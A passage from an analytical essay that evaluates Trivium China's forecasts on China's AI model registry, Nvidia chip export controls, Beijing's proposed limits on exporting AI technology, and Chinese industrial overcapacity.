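In *China's AI Landscape*, a later analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian points out that the registry also leaves out military research, systems that companies use only internally, and services offered abroad. It rarely records updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appear as one entry. Review usually takes two to five months, which makes the approval dates lag behind the technology.

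Subsidies distort the geographic distribution of filings. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing, according to Qian. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Schaefer attributed the concentration in these provinces to the location of the big companies' offices, which must account for much of it. But richer places can also pay more, and some companies may file there, or file at all, because of the money.

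### Checking the forecasts against later data

Schaefer expected thousands more registered tools within a year, and it took about seven months. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the same two types of list, up to November 2025. If the two datasets are comparable, the CAC added over 320 tools a month, slightly more than Schaefer estimated. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries for the same month, but about 13% of those are recommendation, search and other algorithms that don't generate content.

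She also predicted that a few developers of basic models would pull ahead and that competition would move to applications. In the registry, this would mean fewer new general models and many more tools for particular industries. Qian found that leading developers did file fewer new models in 2025, and she thinks this probably reflects consolidation. Companies also kept registering services that run on existing models, and these registrations rose noticeably about three months after DeepSeek released R1.

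Both findings fit the forecast, but the slowdown in filings is poor evidence for it. Once a company has registered its main model, it can release better versions without a new entry. Qian says leading developers spent 2025 mainly improving their models and would still be competing over them in 2026, but the registry doesn't record any of this. Meanwhile, small companies kept arriving. Pi and colleagues found 3,787 registered organisations, 76% of them with a single entry. Repeating Schaefer's sector count on the newer records would be a better test, ideally with multimedia apps in their own category.

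Schaefer also wrote that DeepSeek was no anomaly and that China might well produce other influential models, a prediction that looks good. By July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the startup Moonshot AI, was worrying American policymakers, although Schaefer told the Trivium China podcast that Chinese models were still some way behind the best. Moonshot had three entries in her 2025 spreadsheet, the same number as DeepSeek. She already knew Moonshot was an innovative company, but she could not have learned that from the number of entries.

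Other researchers have used the spreadsheet. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* introduced readers to it and reported Trivium's totals. Qian credits Trivium with inspiring her analysis and says one of her two datasets builds partly on its work. Mistakes in Trivium's older records could therefore have carried over into Qian's, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Still, Schaefer published her data in a form that others could correct and extend, although Trivium sells research for a living and had no obligation to share it.

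## What does Trivium say about chips, export controls and industrial policy?

The companies in Schaefer's spreadsheet need advanced chips to train and run their models, and the best chips come from the American company Nvidia. The United States and its allies use export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods and technology abroad, to keep China from buying the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weakened chip that met the American limits.

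Beijing has responded mainly with controls on minerals. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, so foreign factories can run short if its commerce ministry withholds export licences. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry extended these controls in October 2025 to some goods that foreign companies make outside China with Chinese rare earths or Chinese rare earth technology.

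### The trade war

Polk has followed these exchanges on Trivium's podcast, which released an episode on 13 December 2024 about how Beijing's methods of retaliation were evolving. In the previous ten days, China had announced new mineral controls, which affect everyone who buys the minerals, and opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, which put pressure on a single company.

In May 2025 the United States and China agreed in Geneva to suspend much of their trade war. Soon afterwards Polk, Schaefer and Ether Yin discussed new American technology controls in an episode that Trivium China titled "Weaponizing supply chains + the real-time breakdown of the Geneva détente". "Breakdown" was probably too strong. The two sides were still negotiating that October, even after China greatly expanded its own controls, and at the end of the month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed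 to a year-long truce. But Trivium was right to treat technology controls as a threat to a deal about tariffs.

Polk at first doubted that Washington and Beijing understood the new truce in the same way, especially on rare earths. Chinese exporters had needed a licence for every shipment. The White House said Beijing had promised general licences, which would cover a year of shipments to non-military customers, but Beijing hadn't confirmed this.

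By 5 December 2025 Polk was more optimistic. Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry was issuing general licences, and Trivium China's clients were hearing similar things. He still wasn't sure the Americans accepted that military users would get nothing. But he thought that if the truce could survive two months, it could probably survive a year.

That forecast has held up fairly well. In June 2026 China's foreign ministry didn't mention countermeasures after Washington announced a 12.5% tariff over forced labour, and by late summer Xi was due to make a state visit to Washington. By then Polk, his colleague Cory Combs and a guest were asking on the Trivium China podcast whether the visit was the only thing holding the relationship together. They also discussed why Beijing kept restricting materials that matter to American national security instead of trying to damage the wider American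 economy.

### Would Beijing let in Nvidia's chips?

On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and can train AI models as well as run them. The next day, Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) predicted that Beijing was unlikely to let in H200s on a large scale.

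Trivium thought H200s put two of Beijing's aims in conflict. The chips would help Chinese models keep up with American ones, but they would also slow the adoption of domestic chips, and China wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

Beijing's recent behaviour suggested that the second aim would take priority. In August the CAC had told more than a dozen technology companies to stop buying H20s, according to Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025). In November the authorities banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Trivium China's *Doing their own work well*. The *Financial Times* had also just reported that regulators were considering only limited access to the H200, so the forecast was fairly safe.

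It seemed right within days. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying China was rejecting the chips. But Sacks was relying on news reports, so his statement adds little to them.

The later evidence is mixed. Reuters reported on 14 January 2026 that customs agents had been told to block H200s. But MERICS reports that Beijing approved substantial orders that month from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, for about 400,000 of the chips.

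The orders didn't lead to sales, at least at first. According to the newsletter AI Central, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

So Trivium was right about the result, at least until April, but American conditions contributed to it. The firm returned to the subject in January with *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). Only subscribers can read the answer, so outsiders can't tell whether Trivium changed its forecast.

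### Do the American controls work?

Trivium's free publications don't give a full verdict on this. The H200 note implies that the controls hold back Chinese AI models now but give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise lose to Nvidia.

Supporters of the controls put much less weight on the second effect. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, is falling further behind because of the controls. It compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by 2027. Huawei even planned to release a chip in 2026 that was less powerful than its existing best.

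David Feith made the same argument in 2026 for the Hudson Institute, another think tank. He added that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind one Nvidia released in 2022. His figure for 2027 is also 17 times, so he and CFR probably used the same comparison.

One objection to CFR's view is that Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking many of them together, as the host of ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* pointed out to a guest who shared that view. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is also good enough for DeepSeek to run its V4 model on, according to AI Central.

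Chinese developers also get chips in other ways. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this difference arises because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through Malaysia. The trade figures include ordinary servers too, but servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost at least $350,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. If the estimate is right, the controls have limited Chinese developers less than the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's suggests.

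Trivium doesn't seem to have replied publicly to CFR or Feith. Its views and theirs are compatible up to a point, since Huawei could win more customers in China while its chips fall further behind Nvidia's. Trivium's free work doesn't settle the harder question of whether the income from those customers will eventually let Huawei catch up.

### The June 2026 recap and the October proposals

In Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (6 June 2026), Combs, who heads the firm's research on supply chains and critical minerals, wrote about a set of Chinese export controls that is less well known than the controls on minerals. The mineral controls come under a 2020 law on goods with both civilian and military uses, and Beijing often uses them to retaliate. The other system, which dates from 2001, is a catalogue of civilian technologies that companies may not export, or may export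 only with permission. These include methods for making advanced battery parts and breeding valuable crops. Combs described the catalogue as routine industrial policy, which the United States and most other advanced economies also practise.

Combs thought Beijing was rethinking this second system. The evidence was a March paper by researchers at four state-affiliated science and engineering institutes, who called China's management of the catalogue "weak". They considered it unacceptably opaque and slow now that China led the world in some technologies and faced Western attempts to contain it.

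The researchers proposed a method modelled on American controls, in which a technology has to pass three tests before China restricts it:

- **Necessity:** it is strategically important, and China leads the world in it.
- **Feasibility:** it is mature enough to control, and buyers can't easily get it elsewhere.
- **Impact:** restricting it wouldn't cost China more than its rivals.

In a trial, the researchers picked 63 technologies in which China led or was competing for the lead. The fields included AI, quantum communication, advanced materials, biotechnology and space, according to Ground News (2026), a news aggregator. But they didn't have the time or data to check whether buyers could find substitutes, or to apply the impact test at all. Combs therefore warned readers not to treat the 63 as a list of coming controls. The paper was not a guide to retaliatory controls on minerals either,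 because for those Beijing considers how badly other countries need a material.

Trivium China still expected the paper to inform debate at the highest level. Combs reasoned that research like this doesn't get published in China unless the leadership wants options. This is the weakest step in the argument, because state institutes publish a lot and Combs cited no sign that an official had asked for the paper.

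Stronger evidence came in July, when the *Financial Times* reported that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls and had spoken to Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) covered the report the next day, but its analysis is again available only to subscribers.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built for defence or critical infrastructure.

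Under the draft, exports of other very large models could need permission. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the threshold as 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above it. The draft also covers design technology for some AI and memory chips.

This supports Combs's main point, because within about four months Beijing had proposed using the little-known catalogue to control some of its most advanced technology. Parts of the draft also resemble the researchers' tests. The reference to world-leading capabilities is close to the necessity test. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports an exemption for AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic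 papers, which makes sense under the feasibility test because buyers can already get that technology.

Combs was also right that the 63 technologies were a poor guide to what would come next. The draft adds technologies only in AI, biomedicine and solar power, and none in quantum communication or space.

The official reasons fit the June analysis less well. Combs wrote about protecting China's industrial lead, but the commerce ministry emphasised national security and the risk that someone would use AI to attack sensitive systems. The ministry may have other motives, but a ban on exporting defence agents clearly isn't just about commercial advantage. The two systems now look less separate than Combs suggested.

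The draft doesn't show that the March paper influenced anyone. The ministry says it has adjusted the catalogue routinely since 2001, so a revision was likely at some point anyway. Combs also didn't predict when it would come or single out AI models.

It also leaves open Schaefer's July hypothesis that developers might need permission to release a new model's weights. The exemption covers technology that is already public, but it isn't clear how the ministries would treat the first release of a model above the threshold.

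### Involution and overcapacity

The draft's 12 solar technologies are used to make polysilicon (the raw material for solar panels), wafers and cells. Solar is one of several industries in which Chinese companies have built more factories than they currently need and cut prices until few of them make money. Western governments call this overcapacity and blame Chinese industrial policy (the subsidies and other measures the state uses to build up chosen industries). Beijing prefers the word "involution", meaning companies put in more and more effort without a matching return.

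On the podcast of 5 December 2025, Dinny McMahon, Trivium's head of markets research, argued that the change of word reflected a different view of the problem. Chinese leaders had spoken of overcapacity in late 2023, but dropped the term after European and American officials began using it as a complaint. McMahon accepted that this was partly politics, but said officials had also come to believe that overcapacity can't exist in a global free market, because prices adjust and demand grows. A think tank under China's cabinet gave the example of LG and Samsung, which lost money on flat screens for years in the 1990s before the world switched to them.

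On this view, Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop undercutting one another so that they earn profits, pay better wages and generate tax revenue. It has no reason to close factories just to help foreign competitors. McMahon therefore expected Beijing to close old plants while encouraging investment in more advanced ones.

Recent policies fitted this. The government was trying to get the six largest polysilicon producers to set up a fund to buy out smaller, less efficient ones, but they hadn't yet agreed on who would pay. New two-year plans for steel, building materials and non-ferrous metals called for some closures, without explicit targets, and for more investment in higher-value products. McMahon quoted a senior Party economic official as saying that "there are no sunset industries, only sunset technologies".

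These plans are better evidence than the word, because the word changed in mid-2024, about a year before the policy did. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes fighting disorderly price competition as the newest of three priorities from the 30 July 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Polk and McArver seem to have spotted the shift slightly earlier. In a Trivium China episode that also covered the Politburo's June meeting, they told listeners that momentum was building for a more forceful approach.

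Polk thought it was fair for Western critics to complain that subsidised Chinese companies could drive higher-cost producers elsewhere out of business. But he called the complaint disingenuous for electric cars, because Chinese companies had entered that market first while Western carmakers failed to invest. He doesn't fully answer the critics, since subsidies may be one reason the Chinese companies were first.

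He also said Trivium's research suggested that Chinese industrial policy works best where no Western company is already established. He thought Beijing could repeat its success with electric cars and batteries two or three more times if it picks the right technologies early. He said the detailed research was forthcoming, so the podcast leaves out most of the evidence.

Polk has also presented his views to policy audiences in Washington. In April 2026 he discussed China's new Five-Year Plan and its push into higher-value industries on a Brookings podcast, *What to know about China's economic ambitions and Five-Year Plan* (2026). An undated USCC biography, apparently written for his first testimony before the US-China commission, gives his research focus as monetary policy, capital flows and financial markets. It doesn't include the hearing date or his main claim, so it doesn't help in judging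 his views on industrial policy.

In August 2026, Polk and McMahon devoted a Trivium China episode to the commerce ministry's formal reply to Western accusations of overcapacity, which Polk called the government's first substantial response. They expected Europe to decide the outcome of the dispute.
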